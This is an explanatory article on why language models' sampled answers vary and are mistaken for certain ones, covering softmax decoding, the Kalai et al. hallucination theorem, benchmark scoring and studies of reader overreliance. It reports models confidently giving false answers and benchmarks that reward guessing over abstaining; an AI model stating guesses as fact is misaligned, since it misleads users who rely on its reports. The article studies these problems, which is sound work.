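# Why the probabilistic outputs of language models are mistaken for certain answers, and the harms that follow

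## What a language model's answer is

A large language model is a computer program that computes how probable each possible continuation of a text is. Companies train these models on very large collections of writing and use them to build chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Someone who asks a chatbot a question receives one continuation, written in fluent sentences, and usually does not see the probabilities or the other continuations the model could have produced. The reply is therefore easy to mistake for the only answer the system has, like one from a calculator or a database.

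In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues report asking the language model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and telling it to respond only if it knew the date. In three attempts, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three are wrong, because Kalai's birthday is in autumn. Yet any one of these replies, read alone, looks like something the model had found in a record.

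### From text to scores

The program first cuts the text into tokens. A token may be a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a space, and each one has a number in a fixed vocabulary. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI systems behave differently from run to run, puts the usual size of that vocabulary at tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. The text, known as the context, includes the user's latest message and can also include the company's instructions, the earlier conversation and any documents the system has retrieved.

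A neural network then turns the context into a list of numbers, *h*. For every token *i* in the vocabulary the network also holds a list of numbers that it learned in training, *w*ᵢ, and a constant, *b*ᵢ. The token's score is

*z*ᵢ = *w*ᵢ · *h* + *b*ᵢ

where the dot means: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the products. Hydari and Iqbal work through a toy customer-service case in which the context "refund order please" yields *h* = (1.0, 0.5). The candidate that would look up the order has the list (2.0, 1.0) and no constant, so its score is 2.0 × 1.0 + 1.0 × 0.5 = 2.5. The candidate that would deny the request comes out at −1.0. Real models use far longer lists, but the arithmetic is the same.

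Training adjusts the model's parameters so that tokens that tend to follow a given kind of context get high scores in that context. The calculation has no separate step that checks a candidate token against a record of facts. Facts affect the score only to the extent that training has encoded them in the parameters or the context states them.

### From scores to one word

Scores can be negative and do not add up to anything in particular. A formula called softmax converts them into probabilities:

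*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) ÷ Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

The program applies the exponential function to each score, which makes it positive, then divides the result by the total for all tokens. The resulting probabilities are the output distribution. *T* is the temperature, a setting that the system's operator chooses.

Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is" and only three candidates matter, with invented scores of 4 for Canberra, 3 for Sydney and 1 for Melbourne. At temperature 1, the exponentials of these scores are about 54.6, 20.1 and 2.7, which add up to 77.4. Dividing each by that total gives probabilities of about 70.5% for Canberra, 26% for Sydney and 3.5% for Melbourne. At temperature 0.5, every score doubles before the exponential is taken, and the probabilities become 87.9%, 11.9% and 0.2%. At temperature 2, they move closer together, to 54.7%, 33.1% and 12.2%. Changing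 the temperature doesn't change the ranking of the candidates, but it does change how often the lower-ranked ones are chosen.

Decoding is the rule that turns the distribution into text, and most applications decode by drawing at random. One way to do this is to lay the probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1. At temperature 1, Canberra covers 0 to 0.705, Sydney covers 0.705 to 0.965, and Melbourne covers the rest. The program generates a pseudo-random number and prints the city whose range contains it, so 0.40 gives Canberra and 0.81 gives Sydney. Many services first discard unlikely tokens, keeping either a fixed number of the most likely ones (top-k) or the smallest group whose probabilities reach a set total (top-p), and then rescale the remaining probabilities. Without Melbourne, Canberra would have about 73% and Sydney 27%.

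The chosen token joins the context, and the model repeats the whole calculation for the next one, so one draw can affect the rest of the answer. Once "Sydney" is in the text, continuations that fit Sydney get high probabilities, and the ordinary loop never goes back to replace the word. An article in ACM Queue describes a reply to "Is the sky blue?" that happens to begin with "No" and then gives reasons why the sky is not blue.

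The probability of a whole answer is the probability of its first token, times that of its second given the first, and so on to the end. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that with 50,000 tokens to choose from at each step, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible sequences of 20 tokens, of which the reader sees one.

The model likely gave three different birthdays because no date scored clearly above the others. The probability would then be spread over many dates, and each attempt would draw a new one. The replies all gave a day and a month because that format was probable on every attempt.

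Greedy decoding, which always takes the token with the highest probability instead of drawing one at random, makes the output deterministic but not necessarily correct. Deterministic means that the same input leads to the same output. In the Australian example, greedy decoding gives Canberra every time. If the first two scores were swapped, so that Sydney had 4 and Canberra 3, it would give Sydney every time. This error would be harder to catch than with random draws at temperature 1, which would give Canberra about once in four attempts.

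### Why temperature 0 does not guarantee the same answer

Many services let developers set the temperature to 0. The softmax formula would then divide by zero, so the software usually uses greedy decoding instead. In principle, the reply should then repeat exactly, but it often does not because of how computers add numbers.

Computers store numbers with limited precision and round after each step, so the order of an addition can change its result. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows this for BF16, a 16-bit number format commonly used for language models. Just above 1, BF16 numbers are about 0.008 apart. Adding 0.0016 and 0.0027 to 1.0 one at a time gives exactly 1.0, because each is lost to rounding, but if they are added to each other first, their sum is large enough to round the result up to the next BF16 number.

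Differences of this size matter only when two tokens have nearly equal probabilities. Yuan and colleagues compared two greedy runs of one model on the same question at the point where the texts first differed. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%, so that run printed "have" and continued from there.

The order of addition usually changes from one request to the next because of other customers' requests. A server processes requests in groups, called batches, and the size of the batch affects how the hardware splits up the sums. Willison (2025), in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, summarises work by the company Thinking Machines Lab, which concluded that nearly all such services vary mainly because server load, and therefore batch size, keeps changing. This corrects the popular explanation that parallel processors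 finish in an unpredictable order. The company also published code that makes the result independent of the batch, and used it to run a small model deterministically. The variation at temperature 0 therefore results from how providers run their servers, though customers can seldom do anything about it.

The effect of hardware and batch size on accuracy depends on the task. Yuan and colleagues ran four models with greedy decoding on twelve combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. For one model that writes out long chains of reasoning, the standard deviation in accuracy across the twelve was about 9 percentage points on a small set of competition mathematics problems. It was about 1 point on a second mathematics test, and the variation almost vanished with 32-bit numbers. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a smaller trial that ran one prompt through a model in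 five batch settings. Four outputs matched and one diverged at the 58th token, which shows that a batch can change a greedy reply, but not how often.

Much of this variation affects only the wording. *Self-Referential Induction Increases Response Instability Relative to Unresolvable and Verifiable Questions* (2026) describes 30 trials of each of four questions with checkable answers, such as the derivative of a function. The wording of the replies varied, but every answer was correct. For harder questions, the substance can change too. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) took 500 disputes on which American appeal judges had split and put each one to three models 20 times. Even at temperature 0, the model's choice of winner changed at least once on 10.6% of the questions for Claude 3.5, 43.0% for GPT-4o and 50.4% for Gemini 1.5. These models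 date from 2024, so the percentages may not hold for current ones.

Answers to the same question can also vary for reasons other than decoding or rounding. A provider may update the model, or change the question's context by altering the hidden instructions or retrieving different documents.

### What post-training, reasoning and web search change

A model that has only learned to continue text may answer a question with more questions, since lists of questions are common in writing. Companies therefore add post-training, in which people or other models rate replies and the company uses the ratings to adjust the model's scores. Post-training makes helpful answers more probable, and it can do the same for abstention (a reply such as "I don't know"). Kalai and colleagues also cite research in which it reduced how often models repeated conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. Post-training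 changes the output distribution, but a decoder still has to select from it. The version of DeepSeek-V3 that produced three birthdays was a post-trained chatbot, and its instructions had explicitly allowed it to give no date.

Many recent models write out intermediate steps before they answer, sometimes hidden from the user. The model generates these steps token by token, in the same loop as the answer. They become part of the context, so a correct intermediate result raises the score of the correct conclusion, and an error can carry through to the conclusion. Hydari and Iqbal warn that two different chains of reasoning don't prove that the network searched through alternatives, since the chains may differ only because different tokens were drawn. Some products do run several attempts and select among them, but this is a procedure added around the model. A model that reasons can also give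 different answers to the same question. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model with its temperature fixed at 1, changed its choice of winner on 14 of the 50 legal questions that Blair-Stanek and Van Durme gave it.

Web search adds passages from current pages to the context, which can raise the score of a fact the model did not learn in training. The article in ACM Queue describes search as a promising way to reduce false statements, though the gains depend on the task and the quality of the implementation. But search still leaves more than one possible answer. For *Ask Again*, Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer (2026) collected 60,000 replies from the public websites of ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity in July 2026, sending each of 200 list-type questions 50 times per service and country. Two replies to the same request named different first items 32% of the time. Even when two ChatGPT replies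 reported the same search query and cited the same websites, the similarity of their lists was only 0.82, where 1 means identical. The researchers could not separate the effects of retrieval, decoding and server. Some of their questions also have several good answers, so these figures measure how much replies vary, not how often they are wrong.

### Three meanings of "certain"

People who call an answer certain may mean that the system would give it again, that the model is confident in it, or that it is true. The way a language model generates answers explains why an answer can be certain in one of these senses but not in the others.

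Whether an answer repeats depends on both the distribution and the decoding rule. In the near-tie between "know" and "have", greedy decoding would print the same word every time on a server whose results don't depend on how requests are batched, even though the model gave the two words almost equal probability. In practice, the useful measure is stability, the share of repeated or reworded queries that yield the same answer in substance. Wording is a poor basis for comparison because two replies can differ in every sentence and still agree.

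Confidence is a number or phrase that someone takes as the model's estimate of how likely its answer is to be correct. A token's probability is an imperfect source for it. In the Australian example, the next token settles the answer, so the 70.5% for Canberra can be taken as confidence in Canberra. In ordinary prose, the probability may be divided among "Canberra", "It" and "The", which can all begin the same correct reply. A phrase like "I am certain" is an even weaker source if taken at face value, because the model produces those words the same way it produces the rest of the text, by repeatedly scoring possible tokens and drawing one.

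Whether an answer is true depends on the world, so checking it requires something other than the model's output. Canberra is Australia's capital whatever the scores are. A model can also give the same false answer every time it is asked. In *Unstable Intelligence*, Cicek, Ulu and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT ten times, in identical words, whether each of 719 hypotheses from published business research was true or false. With the 2025 model, GPT-5 mini, 72.9% of the hypotheses received the right verdict all ten times and 13.9% received the wrong verdict all ten times, so about one in six of the verdicts that never changed was wrong. The model was heavily biased towards "true", which produces the same mistake on every attempt, and it was right on only 16.4% of the hypotheses that the original studies had not supported. The test treats one published result as the truth about each hypothesis,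 but even if a fair number of those results were wrong, many verdicts would still be both stable and false.

When a model gives different answers to the same question, the disagreement can reveal a problem, but the most common answer may still be wrong. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 each time, though the correct answer is 1.

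A hallucination is a plausible but false statement that a model presents as fact. The answer "Sydney" is a hallucination whether the model gives it once in four attempts or every time. Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. When a well-calibrated model gives answers at 80% confidence, about 80% of them are right. Automation bias is a person's tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite contrary evidence, or to stop looking for such evidence.

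## Why likely text can be false

When a model has only learned to continue writing, the probability it gives a token estimates how often that token would come next in writing like its training data. After the words "The moon is made of", "cheese" is a likely continuation because many people who write those words are repeating the joke. The model's estimate for "cheese" can be accurate even though the completed sentence is false.

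Post-training raises the probability of replies that graders prefer. A token probability of 70% then means that the model would produce that token 70% of the time at temperature 1, and no longer estimates how often writers use it. If the graders preferred correct replies, correct tokens will tend to have higher probabilities, but neither pretraining nor post-training turns a token's probability into the probability that a statement is true.

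Some falsehoods are likely because many people have written them down. Others arise where the model has learned the form of an answer but not its content. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) reports how three chatbots answered in November 2025 when asked what PGGB stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund" and DeepSeek "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three answers are wrong, though each looks like the expansion of an abbreviation.

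That article appeared in Nature in April 2026 and is the final version of the September 2025 preprint that included the three false birthdays. Three of its four authors work or have worked at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. The article gives a mathematical argument that a model trained only to continue text will make such errors even if every sentence it learned from is true. A separate argument explains why later training leaves many of the errors in place.

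### Why writing a valid answer is harder than recognising one

The proof compares two tasks, generating texts and classifying them. It divides all plausible texts into a set *V* of valid texts, which includes "I don't know", and a set *E* of errors. The training data contain only valid texts. In the generation task, the error rate, err, is the probability that the model produces a text from *E*. In the classification task, a classifier labels each text in a mixture as valid or not, with half the mixture taken from the training data and half picked at random from *E*.

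Any language model can take this test. It labels a text valid if it gives that text a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors, and labels everything else an error. If errᵢᵢᵥ ("is it valid") is the share of labels it gets wrong, then

err ≥ 2 × errᵢᵢᵥ − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

The first correction, |*V*|/|*E*|, is small when a question has many more wrong answers than right ones. The second, δ, is a gap between the model and its training data. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to all texts with a model probability above 1/|*E*| and the share of the training data that those texts make up.

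The factor of 2 comes from how much each mistake counts in the two tasks. Suppose the model gives a false text a probability above the threshold. As a classifier, it wrongly accepts the text, which adds 1/(2|*E*|) to its misclassification rate, because false texts make up half the test and are all equally likely. As a generator, it produces the same text with a probability of more than 1/|*E*|, which adds more than twice as much to its rate of false output.

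The classifier can also fail by rejecting valid texts because the model gives them too low a probability. If these make up 30% of the training data, they add 15 percentage points to the misclassification rate. A model whose totals match the data must also put about 30% of its probability on low-probability texts. Few of those texts are valid and none has a probability above 1/|*E*|, so the valid ones have a total probability of at most |*V*|/|*E*|, and the rest of the 30% is on errors.

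The bound can be nearly exact, as it is for a birthday that never appears in the training data. If we ignore abstention, one date is right and 364 are wrong. Suppose the model gives each date a probability of 1/365. That is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the model labels every date an error. It misclassifies only the true date, which makes up half the test, so its misclassification rate is 50%. No date is above the threshold, so δ is zero. The bound is then 1 − 1/364, or 99.725%, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.726%.

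Ordinary pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to continue text, produces this kind of even spread. The loss for each piece of training text is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave it, and training adjusts the parameters to reduce the average loss. If the text always goes on to state a date, a model that spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates has a loss of 5.9 on an unfamiliar birthday, while one that puts 99% on "I don't know" and spreads the remaining 1% evenly over the dates has a loss of 10.5. Training therefore favours the model that will make up a date.

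### Facts that appear once

A model that has seen enough text seldom misspells a word because spelling follows patterns, but knowing a thousand birthdays doesn't help it predict another. For facts that follow no pattern, Kalai and colleagues derive a lower limit on the hallucination rate that is approximately the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, we should expect a base model (one that has had no post-training) to get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong.

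The birthdays that appear only once in the data can be used to estimate how many others are missing, by a method that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose a birdwatcher has recorded 1,000 birds, and 200 of them are the only one of their species on the list. The chance that the next bird belongs to an unlisted species is then about 20%. Likewise, if a fifth of the birthday statements in the data appear only once, about a fifth of new birthday questions from the same source will be about people whose birthdays are not in the data. The model's errors may fall on these people rather than on those whose birthdays appear once, which it may have memorised.

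The full statement has correction terms here too. With *N* training examples, and writing sr for the share that appear once, it holds with at least 99% probability that

err ≥ sr − 2/|*E*| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

where |*E*| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any one question, 364 for birthdays. With 100 million examples, an sr of 20% and a δ of zero, the limit is about 18%. With one million examples it is below 8%. The round figure of 20% is therefore an approximation for very large collections of text. For country capitals, which recur constantly, sr is close to zero and the bound has no force, in line with how rarely models get them wrong.

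References to books and articles don't fit this explanation well. Publishers, libraries and authors repeat them many times, yet models often invent them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database. An unsuitable model can also err no matter how much text it is trained on. A model that uses only the last two words has no basis for choosing between "her mind" and "his mind" after "completely out of", so if the two are equally common, it will be wrong at least half the time. Counting letters is hard for a similar reason, because the model receives tokens instead of letters. DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning, spelled DEEPSEEK letter by letter and correctly counted one D.

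Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the result about facts seen once, using models small enough to control completely. They trained the models to predict each item from the one before it in 10,000 film records listing actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year. As the share of records that appeared once rose from 0 to 100%, the share of false records in the output rose from about 0 to about 50%. The bound allows the false share to be lower because the mismatch between model and data also grew. When the researchers deliberately made the models overconfident by repeating as little as 5% of the training examples, hallucination fell by up to 40%. The experiment supports the direction of the relationship but gives little evidence of its size in a commercial chatbot. It also isn't a fully independent check, because the two listed reviewers have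 the same initials and employers as two of the people who proved the theorem.

### What the theorem leaves open

A model that always answers "I don't know" never errs, which is consistent with the theorem. Suppose the training text answers a birthday question with the right date 80% of the time and with "I don't know" 20% of the time. When used as a classifier, the model that always abstains rejects the true date, so its misclassification rate is 40%, and doubling that gives 80%. δ is also 80%, because the model puts all its probability on a reply that makes up only 20% of the data. The two cancel, and the bound is just below zero.

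A model can therefore avoid errors on unlearnable facts only by departing from the frequencies in its training text. Pretraining discourages this, but post-training can cause it. Kalai and colleagues treat δ as a weak form of miscalibration, and they cite GPT-4, which was closely calibrated before post-training and less so afterward. But δ compares the model with the frequencies of texts, whereas calibration in the ordinary sense compares confidence with accuracy. A chatbot that declines to answer more often than its training text did can have a large δ and still be well calibrated in the ordinary sense.

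The proof assumes error-free training data and a finite set of plausible texts. For models that answer prompts, it also assumes that training prompts come from the same source as later ones. The result about facts seen once further assumes that each fact has a single wording. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors where these assumptions fail, as they do in practice, but they do not prove this. The theorem also treats a biography with one false date and a biography that is false throughout as equal errors.

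Researchers disagree about whether hallucination is inevitable. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that fundamental limits and imperfect data guarantee some baseline rate. Kalai and colleagues had already offered a counterexample to such claims: a program that looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise replies "I don't know". It never hallucinates, but it can't answer any other question. The disagreement is largely about whether a model must attempt every question. Some errors are unavoidable if it must, because some questions have no answer that anyone could find. When a model may abstain, its error rate depends on how well it chooses which questions to leave unanswered.

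### Why guessing survives later training

Post-training could teach a model to abstain whenever it has little information about the answer. Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests companies use to select and compare models discourage this. Most of these benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else. A random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, while "I don't know" has none, so a model scores higher on average by guessing whenever it has any chance of being right. Of ten influential benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining. In the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades replies on a ten-point scale, and its instructions could lead it to score an abstention lower than a fair answer that contains false statements.

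They propose to penalise errors and to state the penalty in the question. The grader picks a threshold *t* and gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −*t*/(1 − *t*) for a wrong one. If the model's chance of being right is *c*, a guess scores on average

*c* − (1 − *c*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is above zero only when *c* is greater than *t*. At *t* = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points (the preprint misprints it as 2). A model that is 60% confident would average 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 by guessing, so it does better to abstain. Right-or-wrong grading would reward the same guess with an average of 0.6. At 90% confidence the guess averages 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 even with the penalty, and the model should answer.

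No single threshold suits every use. Kalai and colleagues note that a made-up abbreviation does less harm than a made-up capacity limit for a lift, so they want the penalty stated in the question, where a model can respond to it. They concede that real users rarely say how sure they want an answer to be.

In 2025, OpenAI illustrated the problem with SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Its older model, o4-mini, declined to answer 1% of them, answered 24% correctly and got 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52%, answered 22% correctly and got 26% wrong. The older model's accuracy was two points higher, but when the newer model answered, it was right 46% of the time, against 24% for o4-mini. If each correct answer earned one point and each error lost one, o4-mini would score −51 per hundred questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini −4.

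The Nature article adds a rerun that separates the two models' knowledge from their tendency to guess. Under the usual instructions, GPT-5-mini was again slightly less accurate than o4-mini, at 16.0% against 20.6%. When the instructions gave credit only for correct answers and asked for a best guess, GPT-5-mini, the more cautious model, almost stopped abstaining. Its accuracy rose to 21.8%, against 20.2% for o4-mini, and its errors rose from 20.8% to 76.7%.

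Kalai and colleagues also tested a simple safeguard on four larger models in February 2026. The model answered each SimpleQA question twice, compared its two answers and abstained if they disagreed. By arithmetic from the published scores, this cut the errors of Gemini 3 Pro from about 28% of questions to 9%, and those of GPT-5 from 44% to 14%. It also lowered accuracy, from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 49% to 42% for GPT-5. A company that judged the safeguard by accuracy would reject it. When the question stated the scoring rule, the safeguard improved the score of all four models at every penalty tried. (Where errors cost nothing, the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.)

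The arithmetic proves that accuracy tests reward guessing. It doesn't show how far those tests shape the training of a commercial model, and the article doesn't measure that. Experiments that change the reward directly give some evidence that the incentive affects a model's answers when it is part of training. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) describes reinforcement learning, a form of post-training driven by scores, in which "I don't know" earned a moderate reward. Wrong answers fell significantly without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

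Intervening earlier, during pretraining, is harder. In IBM's *The hidden incentives driving AI hallucinations*, Vempala, who helped prove the theorem, considers penalising "I don't know" less than a wrong token, but warns that this might have other undesirable consequences.

### How often current models are wrong

Hallucination rates have fallen over the past year, but the published percentages are easy to misread. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, runs a test of factual recall called AA-Omniscience. Its main score subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones, which is the scoring rule above with *t* = 0.5. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that when the test appeared in November 2025, only 4 of 40 models scored above zero and the best, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 13. By spring 2026 the best score was 33. In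 the latest results, Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

The company also publishes a "hallucination rate", defined as wrong answers divided by all the questions the model failed to answer correctly. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports this rate for Carbon, which Google had not yet released. The 4.2% is a share of the questions Carbon failed to answer correctly, not of all its answers. A model that can answer almost no questions correctly can have an even lower rate. In an earlier version of the results, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1%.

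The shares of right and wrong answers are more informative. Those in the table are calculated from the published scores, ignoring partly correct answers. The row for Carbon depends on the 4.2% figure, which comes from a minor news site, and the GPT-5.5 results are from an earlier edition of the test.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score if errors cost 0 | Score if errors cost 1 | Score if errors cost 3 |
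|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (spring 2026) | 57% | 37% | 6% | 57 | 20 | −54 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 68 | 46 | 2 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 56% | 2% | 42% | 56 | 54 | 50 |

Fable 5.1 gives the most right answers, and someone who can easily check each answer might prefer it. If an error subtracts three times what a right answer adds, Fable 5.1 scores barely better than a model that never answers, while Carbon keeps most of its score. The models answered difficult specialist questions from memory, so everyday error rates should be lower.

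The most useful comparison of models with and without web search uses somewhat older models. *HalluHard* (2026) is a test with 950 opening questions on legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming, each with two follow-ups. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in about 60% of cases without search and 30% with it. GPT-5.2 Thinking hallucinated in 53.8% without search and 38.2% with it. The questions are deliberately hard and a language model judges the answers, so the difference between the rates with and without search is more informative than the rates themselves.

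Search also changed the kind of error. On the research questions, the share of Opus 4.5's references that failed the check fell from 38.6% to 7%, and the share of claims that the cited source did not support fell from 83.9% to 29.5%. With search, the more common error is citing a real source for a claim it does not support, which a reader will miss if they only confirm that the source exists.

Other tasks give very different rates. In *Hunt Instead of Wait* (2026), models analysed databases supplied to them, and most reported only findings that the data supported. Claude 4.5 Sonnet had the highest average rate of unsupported findings, at 4.1%. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026), five models asked for computer code invented between 3.6% and 5.0% of the software packages they named. The best of them only matched the best model of 2024, so progress on recall questions has not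 carried over to every task.

Models make more errors when the answer cannot be known. *HalluWorld* (2026) tests models in small artificial worlds, including a simulated computer terminal, where the researchers know every fact. When the correct response was "cannot determine", even the best models, GPT-5.5 and o3, gave a definite answer or made some other error about 23% of the time.

### Are language models indifferent to truth?

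In *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), the philosophers Hicks, Humphries and Slater call such errors bullshit in Harry Frankfurt's sense. Frankfurt's bullshitter does not care whether what he says is true, whereas a liar keeps track of the truth in order to hide it. They argue that developers built language models to produce convincing text, and that concern for truth plays no part in how the models work. They therefore reject the word "hallucination", which suggests a system that normally perceives the world and sometimes misperceives it, when in fact the same process produces both true and false sentences.

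Much of the evidence above fits this view. Pretraining penalizes a model for unlikely text whether or not the text is true, and the three expansions of PGGB are what one would expect from a system that completes a familiar form. Post-training rewards answers that graders accept, so it cannot teach a model to tell true answers from plausible false ones if the graders cannot tell them apart.

One reply is that models carry internal signals of whether they are likely to be right, and some can estimate their own correctness fairly well. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten openly available models for a related signal. Just before the first word of each response, it took the score of the strongest token that would begin an answer and subtracted the score of the strongest token that would begin an abstention. Given one answerable and one unanswerable question,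 the result was higher for the answerable one about 81% of the time on average, where chance would be 50%. The models therefore had some information about whether they could answer.

Despite this signal, the score still favoured answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions. Nguyen and colleagues traced this preference to about 5% of the components in a typical model. Components in earlier layers pushed towards an answer, and those in later layers pushed back too weakly. A small added program that read these components improved the choice between answering and abstaining by 12.2 percentage points. This is strong evidence that the models contain usable information that their replies do not reflect. But the evidence concerns whether a question has an answer, not whether a given answer is true, and the models were much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

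Another reply is that training can reward accuracy, whatever pretraining did. The fall in wrong answers on AA-Omniscience and the experiments that rewarded models for abstaining both support this. Kalai and colleagues also tested four models with stated penalties for errors, and in all but one case the models abstained more as the required confidence rose, so the penalties did affect their output. But the models didn't abstain enough. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero without the safeguard and would have done better by never answering.

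Hicks, Humphries and Slater could accept these results and still maintain that a system trained to satisfy graders does not care about truth. We can't tell from error rates whether a machine can care about anything. It is easier to test the claim that a model's output has no connection to truth, and the evidence is against it, because the internal signals exist and rewards can strengthen their effect on the reply. It is much less clear how far that effect extends to questions that no grader could check, since the experiments score models on questions whose answers the researchers already know.

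## Why readers take an answer as settled

People who read a chatbot's reply usually have only the text to judge it by, without the probabilities or the alternative answers. This explains why they struggle to tell a well-supported answer from a lucky guess, but not why they so often believe what they read. Researchers have proposed further causes: how people interpret plain statements, the effect of long and fluent prose, what people expect of computers, and how companies train their models. The evidence is much better for some of these than for others.

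### How much readers can tell from the text

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024; published in Nature Machine Intelligence, 2025) compared a model's confidence in its answers with readers' confidence in them.

GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 each answered 350 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a widely used test. To measure each model's confidence in an answer, the researchers rescaled the probabilities of the tokens A, B, C and D to add up to 1 and took the value for the chosen letter. A third model, GPT-4o mini (the paper calls it GPT-4o, which is a larger model), answered 336 trivia questions in a few words. The researchers showed this model its own answer, asked whether that answer was true or false, and used the probability of "true" as its confidence.

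The readers were 301 native English speakers in the United States. Each saw 40 questions with the model's answers and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. In the first experiment, 122 of them read explanations in the model's usual style.

The study measures calibration error and discrimination. To calculate calibration error, the researchers sorted the answers into bands by confidence, took the gap between average confidence and the percentage of right answers in each band, and averaged the gaps over all answers. If readers were 90% confident in a band of answers and 60% of them were right, the gap would be 30 points. Discrimination is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 50%.

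| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, model | 10.4 | 15.4 | 14.1 |
| Calibration error, readers, usual wording | 26.4 | 29.1 | 16.5 |
| Calibration error, readers, matched wording | 15.0 | 22.5 | 11.1 |
| Discrimination, model | 75% | 75% | 78% |
| Discrimination, readers, usual wording | 59% | 60% | 59% |
| Discrimination, readers, matched wording | 69% | 65% | 69% |

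With the usual wording, readers were much worse calibrated than the models on the multiple-choice questions, mainly because they trusted the answers too much. On the trivia questions, the difference was only 2.4 points.

Part of the overestimation may come from the choice of questions. The researchers wanted a wide range of model confidence, so they included many hard questions. GPT-4o mini was right on 85% of a larger trivia sample but on only 63% of the questions in the experiment. Readers who roughly knew its usual accuracy would have overestimated it here. The choice of questions can't explain the result for PaLM 2, which was right about half the time on both the full test and the selected questions.

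The models' probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, while people who read the explanations did little better than chance. This gap in discrimination is stronger evidence that the text leaves out information readers need.

In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues added some of the missing information to the text by telling the models to write explanations that sounded sure, somewhat sure or not sure of the answer. Another 179 people rated these explanations, and they were more confident in the answers when the wording was more confident. The researchers then simulated a chatbot whose wording matched its confidence by keeping only the ratings of explanations whose wording fitted the model's confidence in that answer. Both measures improved for all three models, as the rows for matched wording show.

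The simulation probably overstates the benefit, because the researchers chose the boundaries between low, medium and high confidence that gave the best results on the same data. For GPT-3.5, calibration error averaged 20.3 points and discrimination averaged 65% over all the boundaries they tried, which is still better than with the usual wording. An instruction to sound unsure can also change what a model argues. One GPT-3.5 explanation began by doubting the correct answer, A, and ended by stating that D was correct. In a further experiment with 81 people, the models rewrote their original explanations to sound either more confident or less confident, and the improvement was similar.

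Wording that matched the model's confidence helped readers judge its answers but did not make their own answers more accurate. They could see that an answer was doubtful but did not know enough to replace it. In the multiple-choice experiments, where readers also gave their own answers, they picked the model's 82% of the time. When they picked another, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

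There is some evidence that people become less sure when they can see a model being inconsistent, a warning that readers who see only one reply don't get. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions* (2025) tested this with a model called Theta. Participants answered correctly 67% of the time when Theta was right and 25% when it was wrong. Inconsistency lowered their confidence but had no reliable effect on their accuracy.

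### Why a plain statement sounds certain

We expect speakers who have doubts to mention them, so we take an unqualified statement as a sign of confidence. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, point out that people draw such conclusions from what a conversation leaves unsaid. This inference is unsafe with a language model, because the model can produce the same unqualified sentence whether one answer was much more probable than the rest or several were almost equally probable.

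*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) measured how wording affects reliance. Participants saw a hard geography question, such as the capital of Malawi, and the opening words of an AI's reply, such as "It is most likely", but not the answer itself. They then chose either to use the AI's response or to look the answer up later. For each of French, German and Japanese, 45 bilingual people each judged 30 questions in that language and 30 in English.

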